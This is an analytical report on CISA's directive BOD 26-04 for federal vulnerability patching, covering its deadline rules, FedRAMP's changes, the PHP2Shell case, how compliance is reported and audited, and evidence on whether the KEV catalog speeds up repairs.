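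The deadlines run in calendar days, as InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04* points out. CISA listed a flaw in Ivanti's Sentry product on Thursday 11 June with a due date of Sunday 14 June. It listed the Check Point firewall flaw on Friday 13 November and set the due date for the following Monday, so agencies had to do most of the work over a weekend.

Each catalog entry still has only one due date, although the table can set different deadlines for different machines. An agency therefore cannot rely on that date alone and has to check the exposure of every affected machine.

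### Cloud providers and contractors

Many agencies use commercial cloud services certified by FedRAMP, a government program that assesses their security. FedRAMP (2026) had planned to make new rules on vulnerabilities compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Six days after CISA issued BOD 26-04, FedRAMP changed the compulsory date to 7 December 2026. Providers that are not ready by then can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 if they follow a corrective action plan, which FedRAMP will tell every agency about. After 7 March, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that does not follow the rules.

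FedRAMP's rules are stricter than CISA's on automation, because a provider must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless it has evidence that they cannot. But the rules are also more flexible. A provider can miss the deadline for a listed flaw if it has a valid technical reason, and in some cases it can reduce the danger without fully fixing the flaw, for example by making it unreachable from the internet.

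The new rules also replace the monthly scans that most certified services used. A provider that scans once a month could discover a flaw weeks after a three-day deadline had passed.

Other contractors' duties depend on their contracts. In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, Wiley's lawyers expect agencies to start writing the deadlines into those contracts. They also worry that people will mistake the table for a patching schedule that every company should follow.

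### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October, CISA urged organizations to install new versions of PHP immediately because of two flaws, which researchers called PHP2Shell. PHP is a programming language that, by some estimates, more than 70 percent of websites use. gHale (2026), in *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now*, reports that the flaws allowed attackers to run their own code on a web server without logging in. CISA had not yet seen anyone exploit them and did not put them in the catalog.

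On 24 October, decoy servers belonging to Adel Karimi, who works on security at the AI company Perplexity, recorded an attack. *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) describes it as apparently the first to succeed. The attackers ran 35 commands, according to *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026). The evidence matched only one of the two flaws, but CISA listed both on the evening of Monday 26 October and gave agencies until Thursday to fix them.

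CISA did not disclose its evidence. When Greig asked what it had seen, a spokesperson referred him to the rule that failed attempts also count as exploitation (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*). Security companies had reported thousands of failed attempts. Under that rule, reliable evidence of any one of them would have been enough for a listing, so CISA might have been able to list the bug before 24 October.

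The table was not yet in force, but the case shows how much can depend on one of CISA's own answers. Assume that the flaws gave total control, as the ability to run code on a server normally would. While they were unlisted, the deadline for an exposed server would have depended on whether attackers could automate the exploit:

- If they could, agencies would have had three days. Counting from CISA's warning on 21 October, the deadline would have been 24 October, the day of the first confirmed success.
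- If they could not, agencies would have had 14 days, until 4 November.

Choosing between these answers would have been hard at the time. The security companies Sophos and Palo Alto Networks announced successful attacks and then withdrew their claims. Karimi warned that the setup of his servers made the attack easier, so his results did not show how reliably it would work elsewhere. FedRAMP's rule would have settled the matter by treating the attack as automatable, which would have made the repair somewhat more urgent than necessary if that was wrong.

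Once the vulnerability is listed, the table requires a fix and forensic triage within three days for an exposed server, whether or not attackers can automate the exploit. For an internal server, the deadline would have been three days if attackers could automate the exploit and 14 days if they could not.

A short deadline also does not help an agency find the affected machines or update very old software. Greig notes that it was unclear how many federal systems used PHP, and that experts feared millions of websites ran versions too old to update. CISA told organizations to take systems offline if they could not patch them immediately. The internet-scanning company Censys found that owners had patched more than 10 million of 42 million internet-facing PHP services worldwide by 27 October.

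### CISA's reasons for the faster deadlines

CISA's main argument is that attackers now need less time to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Butera told reporters that AI helps them do both, and that agencies could not spend weeks patching systems that attackers can exploit automatically. In a blog post that CyberScoop quotes, he and CISA's senior technical adviser Jonathan Spring wrote that AI was also helping researchers discover flaws much faster. Agencies therefore have more flaws to fix and less time to fix the urgent ones, so CISA wants them to postpone the rest.

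CISA tested the table at one large agency and found that about 1 percent of vulnerabilities required a fix within three days, while more than 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. CyberScoop reports that these figures come from a single agency, although AFCEA's article presents them as figures for federal agencies in general. An agency with more public websites could have to fix a much larger share within three days.

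Butera said that CISA discussed the deadlines with several agencies beforehand and chose three days instead of 24 hours because it believed agencies could meet that limit. In a LinkedIn post that CyberScoop quotes, Beardsley was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could do so, and expected three-day deadlines to be frequent. Wiley's lawyers called the timetable "bordering on unrealistic".

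CISA's 1 percent figure does not settle this disagreement. Tenable says the figure refers to instances, meaning one flaw on one machine, so an agency with 100,000 unfixed instances would still have 1,000 to fix within three days. The number of separate emergencies also matters, because each one requires people to drop other work. CISA added almost one flaw a day to the catalog in 2026. If a third of those flaws had three-day deadlines, agencies would have a new urgent flaw to fix about every three days, roughly when the previous fix was due.

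The table also puts public machines ahead of internal ones. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* reports CISA's explanation that attackers inside a network mostly use stolen passwords and weak settings, which patching does not address. Better settings, dividing the network into separate parts and stronger login checks do more to stop them. This is a reasonable basis for postponing most internal fixes. But attackers sometimes use a second flaw to extend their access, and an unlisted flaw may still be unfixed when they arrive because its repair was left for an upgrade.

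### Whether the mandate is still narrow

Under BOD 22-01, an agency only had to look up a flaw's due date and fix every affected machine by then. BOD 26-04 requires less work on low-risk flaws, but an agency must know much more about its machines before it can tell what it has to do.

The judgment about exposure affects many of the deadlines. For a given flaw, there are eight possible sets of answers to the questions about the catalog, automation and control. In six of these, moving a machine from "internal" to "exposed" shortens the deadline. The consequences of a mistake depend mainly on whether the flaw is in the catalog:

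| Answers about the flaw | Deadline if internal | Deadline if exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Listed, automatable, total control | 3 days | 3 days |
| Listed, automatable, partial control | 14 days | 3 days |
| Listed, not automatable, total control | 14 days | 3 days |
| Listed, not automatable, partial control | 14 days | 14 days |
| Unlisted, automatable, total control | 60 days | 3 days |
| Unlisted, automatable, partial control | 60 days | 14 days |
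| Unlisted, not automatable, total control | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| Unlisted, not automatable, partial control | Next upgrade | 60 days |

If an agency wrongly classes an exposed machine as internal, it could fix a flaw in the catalog up to 11 days late while believing it has complied, and it might also skip forensic triage. For a flaw outside the catalog, the fix could come 57 days late or wait for an upgrade that is years away. The order to fix catalog flaws is therefore still fairly narrow, while the new duties for other flaws depend much more on the agency's own judgment.

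Some of these mistakes will be honest. An agency may have forgotten a server, or may not know that someone has connected it to the internet. CISA requires agencies to identify and label their exposed machines continuously, but they cannot label machines they do not know about. Beardsley and Dupreay also describe cases where the right answer is unclear. For example, if researchers discover a flaw that could make a firewall let everyone through, an internal server behind it may or may not count as exposed before anyone has exploited the flaw.

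An agency short of staff also has a reason to classify doubtful cases as "internal", since that usually gives it more time. Outsiders can test this classification better than most judgments about risk, because they can try to reach the machine from the internet if they know which addresses belong to the agency.

The two combinations that let a fix wait for the next upgrade set no date, and agencies largely control when they upgrade, so these duties are too loose to count as narrow mandates. But CISA has not given up much, because neither of its earlier orders set a deadline for unlisted flaws on internal machines.

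Every deadline under BOD 22-01 came with a known remedy, because CISA lists only flaws that have one. The new table also covers flaws outside the catalog, including those with no patch, and Wiley's lawyers criticize the guidance for not addressing flaws that have no patch. An agency could have three days to deal with an unlisted flaw on a public server before the vendor has released an update. It could take the server off the internet to gain time, but if the public depends on the service, this might do more immediate harm than the flaw.

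## How agencies' compliance is reported and checked

CISA has two main ways of checking whether an agency has fixed a flaw. The agency scans its own network and sends the results to a dashboard that CISA can read, and CISA scans the agency's internet-facing machines from outside. When scans cannot show whether a flaw has been fixed, CISA relies on what the agency reports.

### From an agency's scanner to CISA

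The agency's scan results reach CISA through Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM), a program that DHS set up in 2012 to help agencies monitor their networks. GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025) puts its estimated cost through 2031 at around $10 billion. DHS pays for the monitoring tools at first, and agencies then pay to keep them running. The data moves in four steps:

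1. Tools on the agency's network record which machines are connected to it and what software they run.
2. A collection point compares these records with what the agency expects, such as the required settings for each machine.
3. The agency's own dashboard displays the results.
4. CISA's federal dashboard draws on all the agency dashboards, so CISA and OMB can look across the civilian government.

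Since December 2021, the system has also tagged any flaw in the KEV catalog, so CISA and the agencies do not have to match entries by hand.

CISA's *BOD 23-01* sets the minimum pace for this work. Since 3 April 2023, agencies have had to search for networked machines every 7 days, start a vulnerability scan of all of them every 14 days, and begin loading the results into their dashboards within 72 hours. Where possible, the scanner must log in to each machine or use software installed on it, because this makes outdated programs much easier to find. The order also gave CISA's analysts access to data on individual machines. It required agencies to start sending records of the scans, as well as the results, once CISA had published a format, so that CISA could check how often and how thoroughly each agency scans.

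Scanning every two weeks suited the two-week deadlines of BOD 22-01 better than the three-day deadlines of BOD 26-04. Suppose an agency scans a server on a Sunday, CISA lists a flaw in its software on Monday with three days to fix it, and the agency patches the server eight days after the listing. The next scan, two weeks after the first, finds a patched server. CISA can tell that the agency fixed the flaw between the scans, but not that the fix was five days late. CISA can also request a special scan, but the agency has 72 hours to start it and seven days to provide the results. Daily scans show much more precisely when a flaw was fixed, but BOD 23-01 does not require them.

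Some agencies were slow to connect to the federal dashboard. Under BOD 22-01, they could report through CyberScope, a separate government system, at first quarterly and then, from October 2022, every two weeks. BOD 26-04 made automated reporting through CDM an immediate requirement, according to ExecutiveGov. From 7 December 2026, agencies that still do not report automatically must also send CISA a machine-readable list of their publicly accessible devices every seven days. IANS Research notes in *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) that the dashboard is useful only if agencies keep it up to date, and is skeptical of manual updates.

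### What the dashboard misses

When GAO surveyed 23 large civilian agencies for its 2025 audit, officials at 22 said that the CDM program had helped reduce their exposure to attack. But 21 of the agencies had not fully installed the tools for network security and data protection, and several blamed a lack of guidance from CISA.

A missing or incorrect record of a machine is probably the more serious problem for patching deadlines. OMB requires agencies to report at least 90 percent of their government-furnished equipment through CDM, so an agency with 50,000 machines could leave out 5,000 and still meet the target. Officials at seven agencies told GAO they had to correct errors in the data by hand. GAO had looked more closely at three agencies in 2020 and found that none had effectively met all the key requirements for managing their inventories. One of them, the Indian Health Service, was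 still documenting its hardware in May 2025.

BOD 23-01 also excludes short-lived systems such as containers, which are packaged programs that may run only briefly, and software that an outside company manages and supplies over the internet. The patching deadlines can still apply to outside systems. Under BOD 22-01, a commercial cloud provider reported outstanding flaws to the agency that used its service, and that agency reported to CISA. A federal agency that ran a service for another agency reported to CISA directly.

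### CISA's scans from outside

CISA scans agencies' internet-facing systems for vulnerabilities and faulty settings, so it can find many flaws without relying on agencies' own reports. Each agency gets a weekly report from these "cyber hygiene" scans that lists the flaws, the affected systems and advice on fixing them. According to GAO, CISA has also sent daily notices since June 2019 of newly detected flaws in the two highest severity bands. When CISA issued BOD 22-01, it was preparing to flag vulnerabilities from the catalog in the weekly reports and to send an alert within 24 hours of first detecting one on an agency's system.

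These scans find what an attacker without a password could find from the internet, so they miss internal machines and any flaw that a scanner can detect only after logging in.

Agencies can also block CISA's scans. IANS Research says that many have blocked the internet addresses that CISA scans from, and that BOD 26-04 requires them to remove those blocks immediately. The blocks may not have been deliberate evasion, since security teams and automatic defenses often block any outsider that keeps probing a network. Whatever the reason, a block makes an agency look safer to CISA than it is.

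| Source of information | What CISA can learn from it | What CISA can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's internal scans, through CDM | Flaws on internal and public machines, including laptops | Machines missing from the inventory, short-lived systems, outside software services, and the exact date of a fix |
| CISA's external scans | Flaws visible from the internet, whether or not the agency has reported them | Internal machines, flaws that require a login to detect, and systems that block the scans |
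| The agency's written reports | Work that scanners cannot check, the status of outside services, and reasons for delay | Anything the agency has overlooked or misunderstood |

### What happens when an agency is late

CISA has few ways to punish an agency. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, BOD 22-01 required agencies to report their progress but did not penalize those that missed a deadline. CISA does not levy fines, and a fine would only move public money from one part of the government to another.

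CISA does not grant waivers. Under BOD 22-01, an agency that could not fix a flaw in time had to remove the affected machine from its network or isolate it. CISA still asked agencies having difficulty to contact it to discuss their options and estimate when the fix would be ready. An agency could therefore violate the directive while working to a timetable that CISA knew about.

DHS had been more flexible in 2018, when it gave agencies a temporary exception from one part of an order on email security because more than 50 of them could not comply without changing email suppliers. Their suppliers did not let them switch off an outdated form of encryption, and DHS began negotiating with the suppliers on the agencies' behalf.

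Most of the pressure on a late agency comes from its superiors. CISA sends out scorecards on agencies' compliance. BOD 22-01 required CISA to report each year on agencies' progress and unresolved problems to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the OMB Director and the National Cyber Director, who advises the President. BOD 23-01 requires a similar annual report on scanning, plus quarterly reports to OMB.

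The Senate committee that handled FISMA in 2014 expected OMB to enforce security rules through its power over agencies' budgets. In the episode GAO describes, however, the budget came up mainly as a way to help agencies comply. In March 2019, DHS suggested that OMB check whether agencies were using all their available resources and provide extra money for carrying out directives. OMB then contacted the agencies that had cited their budget as an obstacle. This was a sensible response to agencies with old equipment and too few specialists, but it puts less pressure on an agency that simply gives patching a low priority.

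### GAO's 2020 audit

The fullest public check on whether agencies obey directives is still GAO's audit of February 2020. DHS had issued eight directives by then, and GAO examined the five whose requirements still applied in December 2018. It analyzed DHS's scan data for the whole civilian government and checked the records of 12 agencies against the directives. GAO chose the 12 at random from agencies that had spent more than $30 million on cybersecurity in 2017, so the sample gives little evidence about the smallest agencies.

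GAO concluded that the directives had often been effective, but that agencies had missed deadlines under four of the five. Results also varied widely with the kind of work each directive required.

### Critical flaws on internet-facing systems

In the four years after DHS issued BOD 15-01, agencies fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 critical vulnerabilities (69 percent) within the directive's 30-day limit. DHS confirmed the fixes with its own scans, which makes these some of the most reliable figures in the audit.

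| Year, from 21 May to 20 May | Fixed within 30 days | Median time to fix | Average time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 58% | 16 days | 53 days |
| 2016–17 | 87% | 6 days | 18 days |
| 2017–18 | 85% | 6 days | 13 days |
| 2018–19 | 61% | 11 days | 34 days |

The averages are much higher than the medians because a few flaws stayed open for a very long time. DHS told Congress that repairs got faster partly because of clear expectations and deadlines. That is plausible, since agencies had no fixed deadline for critical flaws before 2015, but the table has no figures from before the directive for comparison. The workload was also light, since the 3,600 flaws came to about nine a year for each of the 99 agencies CISA was tracking.

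DHS blamed the fall in the last year on the 35-day partial government shutdown of late 2018 and early 2019, when many of the people who fix vulnerabilities were on furlough. The shutdown probably explains only part of the fall. It could interrupt a 30-day repair period only if DHS found the flaw during the shutdown or in the 30 days before it, which together make up 65 days, or 18 percent of the year. If agencies had fixed none of those flaws on time and 85 percent of the rest, their previous rate, the figure for the year would have been about 70 percent, but it was 61 percent. The backlog that staff faced when they returned may account for some of the difference, as may an unusually large number of flaws found around the time of the shutdown.

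### Network devices and Kaspersky software

BOD 16-02 required agencies to secure certain firewalls and other network equipment within 45 days. Six months later, they had dealt with only about half of the affected devices. CISA reported that they had finished by October 2018, nearly two years after the deadline, and had secured more than 11,000 devices. Agencies had to replace many devices that manufacturers no longer supported, including some essential to the agencies' work, and 45 days left little time to buy and install new ones.

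CISA did not check these results itself because the devices were inside the agencies' networks. Of the 12 sampled agencies, five reported finishing by the deadline, and another five filed monthly progress reports until they finished between April 2017 and October 2018. The remaining two could not show GAO that they had done everything the directive required, although DHS had closed the directive and reported that all agencies were finished. These two agencies may have done the work and kept poor records, but CISA had no independent evidence either way.

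Agencies complied much faster with BOD 17-01, the order to remove Kaspersky products. It gave them 30 days to look for the software, 60 days to plan its removal and 90 days to start removing it. By April 2018, seven months after DHS issued the order, officials at every civilian agency had said that their agency either had none of the products or had removed them. Ten of the 12 sampled agencies found no Kaspersky products. Of the other two, one removed them before its plan was due and the other finished on 6 December 2017.

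Most of the sampled agencies therefore had very little to do, which makes the high compliance less impressive than it looks. The order also applied only to Kaspersky-branded products, so agencies did not have to look for Kaspersky code inside other companies' software, where it would have been much harder to find. DHS again relied on the agencies' own reports of compliance.

### Email and web security

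BOD 18-01 required agencies to adopt common protections for their email and websites. For example, they had to encrypt connections to all their public websites and tell other mail systems to reject messages that falsely claimed to come from the agency. Anyone can test such settings from the internet, and DHS did so with its own scanner.

By May 2019, between 83 and 99 percent of agencies' domains met each requirement, but only 6 of the 83 agencies in GAO's analysis (7 percent) met every requirement on every domain. The number was the same as in October 2018 because three agencies had reached full compliance and three others were no longer fully compliant.

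Both results are correct, but the share of domains is a better guide to how well the public was protected, while the share of agencies shows how few complied fully. Full compliance is harder for agencies with more systems, and one sampled agency had 2 email domains and 10 web hosts while another had 262 email domains and 2,848 web hosts. If each host had a 99 percent chance of passing, independently of the others, an agency with 10 hosts would have a 90 percent chance of passing on all of them, and an agency with 100 would have a 37 percent chance. An agency could also lose full compliance by putting a new website online with one wrong setting.

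### High-value systems

BOD 18-02 covered the government's most important systems. DHS had to send specialists to examine them, and agencies then had 30 days to fix any serious weakness. If they did not, they had to send DHS a plan and regular updates.

This time DHS also fell behind. The 212 systems in the top tier each needed two assessments every three years, or at least 142 a year in total. DHS completed 61 in fiscal year 2018 and 73 in 2019, and the program's manager told GAO that it lacked the resources to do them all. No one could assess another 639 systems in the lower tiers because DHS had not yet published instructions.

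The 134 completed assessments identified 196 major or critical weaknesses. Agencies missed the 30-day limit for 160 of these, and 75 were still open in early October 2019. Many repairs required much more work than installing a patch. One sampled agency had to redesign part of its network and expected this to take more than a year. GAO criticized DHS for measuring success by the share of weaknesses fixed within 30 days, even though DHS's directive allowed agencies to submit a plan for those that would take longer.

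### Which reports DHS checked

GAO mainly criticized DHS for checking compliance with some directives but not others. DHS's scans covered the directives on critical flaws and on email and web security. It accepted agencies' reports on the directives for network devices, Kaspersky products and high-value systems without independently confirming that the agencies had met the requirements. DHS's draft procedures required it to validate that agencies had met every requirement before it closed a directive.

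CISA replied that its scans could not reach many of the affected machines, and that some of the weaknesses were in working practices that no scanner could assess. It had no automatic way to look inside the networks and too few people to inspect them by hand. GAO accepted that CISA could not check everything, but said it could still have chosen some reports to verify based on risk. This is a strong point, because even a few inspections could have shown CISA how much to trust the other reports, and agencies would have known they might be inspected.

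GAO has since marked all four of its recommendations as implemented:

- In March 2020, DHS completed a procedure for consulting NIST and other interested agencies earlier. NIST officials had complained that they often saw a directive only a week or two before DHS issued it.
- By July 2020, DHS had changed its target for high-value systems to separate faulty settings, which agencies can correct quickly, from structural problems that take longer. The new goal was to fix 75 percent of the serious faulty settings within 30 days.
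- In March 2021, DHS issued guidance on the lower-tier systems and merged its two kinds of assessment into one. It also hired more staff to carry out the assessments.
- In April 2021, CISA added a risk-based approach to validating selected agency reports to its written procedures.

The last change formally addresses the main criticism, but GAO closed the recommendation because CISA had updated a document, and GAO's entry does not give the number of reports CISA has checked since. BOD 23-01 probably made more practical difference because it gave CISA's analysts data from inside agency networks that they had lacked in 2020.

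### The Cisco firewalls of 2025

CISA's emergency directive *ED 25-03*, issued on 25 September 2025, tested how far it could rely on agencies' own reports. The directive covered two flaws in Cisco's Adaptive Security Appliance (ASA) and Firepower firewalls, one that let an attacker run code on the firewall remotely and another that let an attacker gain greater privileges. Agencies had to find all their affected devices, check them for intruders, disconnect those that Cisco no longer supported and update the rest. They had until 2 October to send CISA a complete inventory and an account of what they had done, according to SecurityWeek.

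Some agencies' reports on their Cisco devices were wrong. On 12 November, CISA announced in *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* (2025) that "multiple organizations" believed they had installed the necessary updates but had not reached the minimum safe version. It did not say whether these were federal agencies. In the guidance itself, quoted in Help Net Security's *"Patched" but still exposed*, CISA wrote that it had examined the data agencies reported and found devices "marked as 'patched'" that ran a version still open to the same attacks. CISA added that it was tracking active exploitation of those versions in civilian agencies.

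CISA did not say how many devices or agencies were affected, so the case does not show how often such reports are wrong. The mistakes seem to have been honest. Some agencies could not find the latest software versions for their devices, and CISA responded by listing the minimum versions that fixed both flaws. Cyber Security News' *CISA Warns of Federal Agencies Not Fully Patching Actively Exploited Cisco ASA* reports that agencies with unsafe devices had to resubmit their reports, and that CISA would contact them directly to make sure they corrected the problem.

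CISA caught the errors by studying the agencies' own reports, which must therefore have included enough detail, presumably the software version, to show that devices listed as "patched" were not. If CISA had asked only whether each device was patched, it would have needed another source to find the errors. Even so, CISA did not issue its correction until almost six weeks after the inventories were due, and attackers could use the flaws in the meantime.

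A further problem emerged in April 2026. MeriTalk reports that CISA was monitoring civilian agencies' Cisco devices when it detected FIRESTARTER, malware that could survive an update. An agency could have installed the right version, reported this accurately and still had an intruder on its firewall. CISA added further actions for agencies to the emergency directive the same day.

An update to a separate emergency directive, ED 26-03, covers another group of Cisco products, which manage connections between an organization's offices. It requires agencies to send CISA logs of activity on their systems and to confirm that they have done so. CISA's analysts can then search the logs for signs of an intruder that the agency missed. This takes far more work than reading a version number, and it would be hard to repeat for each of the hundreds of flaws that CISA now adds to the catalog every year.

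## Whether the catalog speeds up repair

CISA can check whether an agency has fixed a flaw, but not whether the agency would have fixed it just as quickly without the catalog. GAO's 2020 audit doesn't help, because CISA created the catalog the following year. Most of the public evidence comes from companies whose business is scanning other organizations' machines, and most of those organizations were not bound by the directive.

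### Bitsight's scans of 1.4 million organizations

The broadest comparison comes from Bitsight, a company that scans the internet and rates organizations' security. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) uses Bitsight's 2023 scans of 1.4 million companies, schools, governments and other bodies. About 35 percent had at least one flaw from the catalog that year. Bitsight sells its ratings, so it gains when customers worry about flaws that outsiders can see.

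The scanners could recognize 7,772 vulnerabilities, including 195 in the catalog, roughly a fifth of the catalog's entries. They looked only at internet-facing machines and did not try to break in, so the study covers almost no flaws in browsers, office software or internal servers. An analyst writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, found a similar limit in Shodan, a search engine that also scans from outside. Shodan could identify only 200 to 250 of about 1,380 flaws in the catalog, and it could wrongly report or miss even those.

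Edwards measured repair times with survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to follow patients after a diagnosis. Some organizations have still not fixed a flaw when the study ends, and leaving them out would make repair look faster than it was. Survival analysis counts each organization for as long as the scanners can follow it. Suppose 100 organizations have a flaw and 20 fix it in the first month, leaving 80 percent unfixed. The study then ends for 30 of the rest because the scanners found them late. If 10 of the 50 still under observation fix the flaw in the second month, the estimated share unfixed falls by a fifth, from 80 percent to 64 percent. The median repair time is the point at which this share reaches half.

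For listed flaws, the median was 174 days. For all others, it was 621 days.

### Why listed flaws might be repaired sooner anyway

Severity may explain some of the difference in repair speed that The Record's *Organizations patch CISA KEV list bugs 3.5 times faster than others* presented as the catalog's "tangibly positive effect". Nearly 60 percent of the listed flaws in the sample had a critical CVSS score, compared with 30 percent of the unlisted ones, and organizations tend to fix critical flaws first whether or not CISA has listed them.

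Edwards therefore compared flaws of similar severity:

| Severity | How much faster organizations fixed listed flaws |
|---|---|
| Critical | 2.6 times |
| High | 1.8 times |
| Medium | Almost no difference |

The overall ratio of 621 to 174 is about 3.6, larger than the ratio in any of these bands. Some of the overall difference must therefore come from the larger share of critical flaws in the catalog.

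The results are least favorable to the catalog for medium-severity flaws, where a listing should matter most because the score gives nobody a reason to hurry. If organizations had been following the catalog closely, they would have fixed listed medium flaws well before unlisted ones. Many seem to have still gone by severity and used the catalog at most to choose among flaws that already seemed serious. The sample of listed medium flaws is small, though, since most of the 195 listed flaws were critical.

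Attackers are known to have used every listed flaw, which is not true of unlisted flaws of equal severity. Often the vendor has issued an urgent warning and journalists have written about the attacks, so an organization may act without looking at the catalog. In Edwards' figures, organizations fixed flaws known to be used in ransomware campaigns 2.5 times faster, on average, than other listed flaws. CISA did not start marking those flaws in the catalog until October 2023, so for most of the study period organizations must have been reacting to something other than the catalog's ransomware label.

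Listed flaws also tend to be in popular software. The median listed flaw affected 2.6 times as many organizations as the median unlisted one. Updates for widely used products are probably better known.

The timing of the scans is another source of error. Bitsight began looking for one Microsoft Exchange flaw from 2020 only in September 2023. By then the scanners found only organizations that had not patched promptly, none of which had met CISA's deadline. Bitsight adds the most urgent flaws to its scanners sooner, which probably makes repairs of unlisted flaws look slower. Edwards checked for this problem in some of his models and found that it mattered far less than severity, ransomware use and the length of the deadline. This makes his results on deadlines more credible, but it leaves open how much scan timing distorts the comparison with unlisted flaws, which have no CISA deadline.

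### Federal agencies and everyone else

Comparing federal agencies with other organizations avoids some of these problems, because both groups face the same listed flaws and read the same news. Only the agencies had to meet the deadlines. Edwards found that, on average, the agencies fixed 63 percent more listed flaws on time than the other organizations did.

The 63 percent is a relative figure, and the absolute difference averaged about 15 percentage points. Together these imply on-time rates of very roughly 39 percent for agencies and 24 percent for others. The gap was wider for critical flaws with a one-week deadline, where agencies fixed 53.6 percent on time and other organizations 34.2 percent. Edwards and Bitsight's press release both give the relative advantage there as 56 percent. Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* (2024) reported that agencies fix flaws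 "65% faster", but the 63 percent compares how often deadlines were met, not how quickly flaws were fixed. A group that is only a few days quicker can meet many more deadlines if those days fall around the due date.

Agencies missed the deadline for nearly half the flaws even in their better category. On-time rates also varied widely by flaw. Across all organizations, the rate was over 60 percent for BlueKeep, a well-known Windows flaw, but about 9 percent for a critical flaw in Microsoft Exchange.

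Edwards concludes that binding directives "are improving" federal repair rates. That may well be right, but agencies differ from the other organizations in ways that could produce the same gap, including size. In Bitsight's data, organizations with more employees fixed listed flaws faster, probably because they had better records of their machines and clearer repair plans. Many federal agencies are very large, and Edwards compared them with a population that included a great many small organizations.

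Agencies also had to meet the deadlines in BOD 19-02, which CISA had kept in force alongside the catalog and which covered serious flaws on internet-facing systems. Bitsight can see only those systems, and most of the listed flaws it tracked were critical. Agencies might therefore have done almost as well without the catalog. This matters less for the broader question about narrow mandates, since both orders named specific flaws and set dates for fixing them.

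Older research offers some evidence that federal agencies were not always ahead. The economists Raviv Murciano-Goroff, Ran Zhuo and Shane Greenstein followed medium and large US organizations that ran the Apache web server between 2000 and 2018, before the catalog existed. According to NBER's summary of their work, *Software Vulnerability Management* (2024), 68 percent of the organizations had a known severe flaw in an average month, and 57 percent had one that an available update would have fixed. Organizations updated faster when a release fixed more severe flaws, but being in the government sector had no consistent effect. If the same was true of federal agencies, their lead in Bitsight's data is fairly new. However, the study covered only one product and does not separate federal agencies from state and local governments, which Bitsight found to be slow.

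The 15-point gap could also understate the catalog's effect. Private organizations use the catalog voluntarily, and if it speeds up their repairs too, the comparison measures only the additional effect of making the deadlines compulsory.

### CISA's own figures

CISA published its own results in 2023, when the catalog passed 1,000 entries. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, by Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, reports that agencies had fixed more than 12 million instances of listed flaws since November 2021, over 7 million of them in 2023. It also reports that the share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72 percent. Goldstein, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, told a House hearing that agencies' exposure through listed flaws on internet-facing systems fell by 79 percent between fiscal years 2022 and 2023, even though the catalog was growing (The Record's *CISA*).

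The most useful figure in the blog post covers state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators that voluntarily signed up for CISA's vulnerability scans but were not subject to its directives. Their share of listed flaws exposed for 45 days or more fell by 31 percent, less than half the federal reduction. If both groups had started with 20 percent of their listed flaws exposed that long, the agencies would have ended with 5.6 percent and the volunteers with 13.8 percent.

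The volunteers are the closest thing to a control group in CISA's figures, and the comparison favors the directives. If agencies would otherwise have improved by the same 31 percent as the volunteers, something specific to agencies cut the remainder by a further 59 percent. However, Goldstein and colleagues do not give either group's starting level or the dates they compared. If agencies started with many more long-standing flaws, they had more easy improvements to make. The federal numbers may also draw on scans from inside agency networks, while the volunteers' numbers come from CISA's outside scans.

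CISA's figures also leave out how many flaws agencies failed to fix and how many they fixed by the due date. Without these, the 12 million repairs could reflect either excellent compliance or poor compliance with a very large task. The count would have risen even without better compliance, because CISA listed more flaws and more agencies connected to its dashboard. The government's *FY22-23 Priority Goals* aimed for only half of agencies to meet the directive's requirement for automated reporting by the end of September 2023, so the group of agencies CISA counted was probably changing as it measured progress.

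CISA's last figures are for average repair time, which was nine days shorter for listed flaws than for unlisted ones, and 36 days shorter for listed flaws on internet-facing systems. These differences are surprisingly small compared with the 447 days between Bitsight's medians. CISA may have averaged only completed repairs, which would exclude flaws that organizations never fixed, but the post does not explain the calculation or identify the organizations it covers.

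### What a proper comparison would need

To isolate the directive's effect, a researcher would have to compare how quickly agencies and similar organizations fix listed and unlisted flaws that are equally severe and exploited to a similar extent. Suppose agencies fix 54 percent of the listed flaws within three weeks and the other organizations fix 34 percent, a lead of 20 points. If agencies also lead by 14 points on the unlisted flaws, 44 percent to 30, most of their advantage does not come from listing. The remaining 6 points would be a better estimate of the directive's effect. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

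The catalog's omissions and delays make such a study possible. VulnCheck's longer list contains thousands of exploited flaws that CISA has not listed, and CISA lists some others only after the attacks have become public. For the flaws listed late, a researcher could check whether the rate of repair jumps just after the listing, and whether the jump is larger at agencies than at firms.

Even this design could mislead if agencies fix listed flaws faster by neglecting the rest. The gap between the two sets would then widen partly because repairs of unlisted flaws had slowed, and the order would look more beneficial than it was. A study of the catalog should therefore report what happened to unlisted flaws as a separate result. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) includes this tradeoff in a mathematical model, in which defenders divide a limited patching budget between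 a public catalog and a queue ordered by score. Its main point is that attackers can respond to whichever rule defenders adopt, so a rule that would have done best against past attacks may not do best against future ones.

A small French study illustrates why the control group is worth the trouble. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) describes scans of 129 organizations in March 2026, of which 43 received a report on their security. When the researchers repeated the scans eight months later, they rechecked 79 serious findings:

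| | Serious findings rechecked | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations that received a report | 44 | 23 (52%) |
| Organizations that did not | 35 | 19 (54%) |

Without the second group for comparison, the reports would seem to have prompted the repair of half the problems. The numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction, and a report from researchers carries much less weight than a federal order. But a large share of serious problems evidently goes away without outside pressure, through routine updates and replacements.

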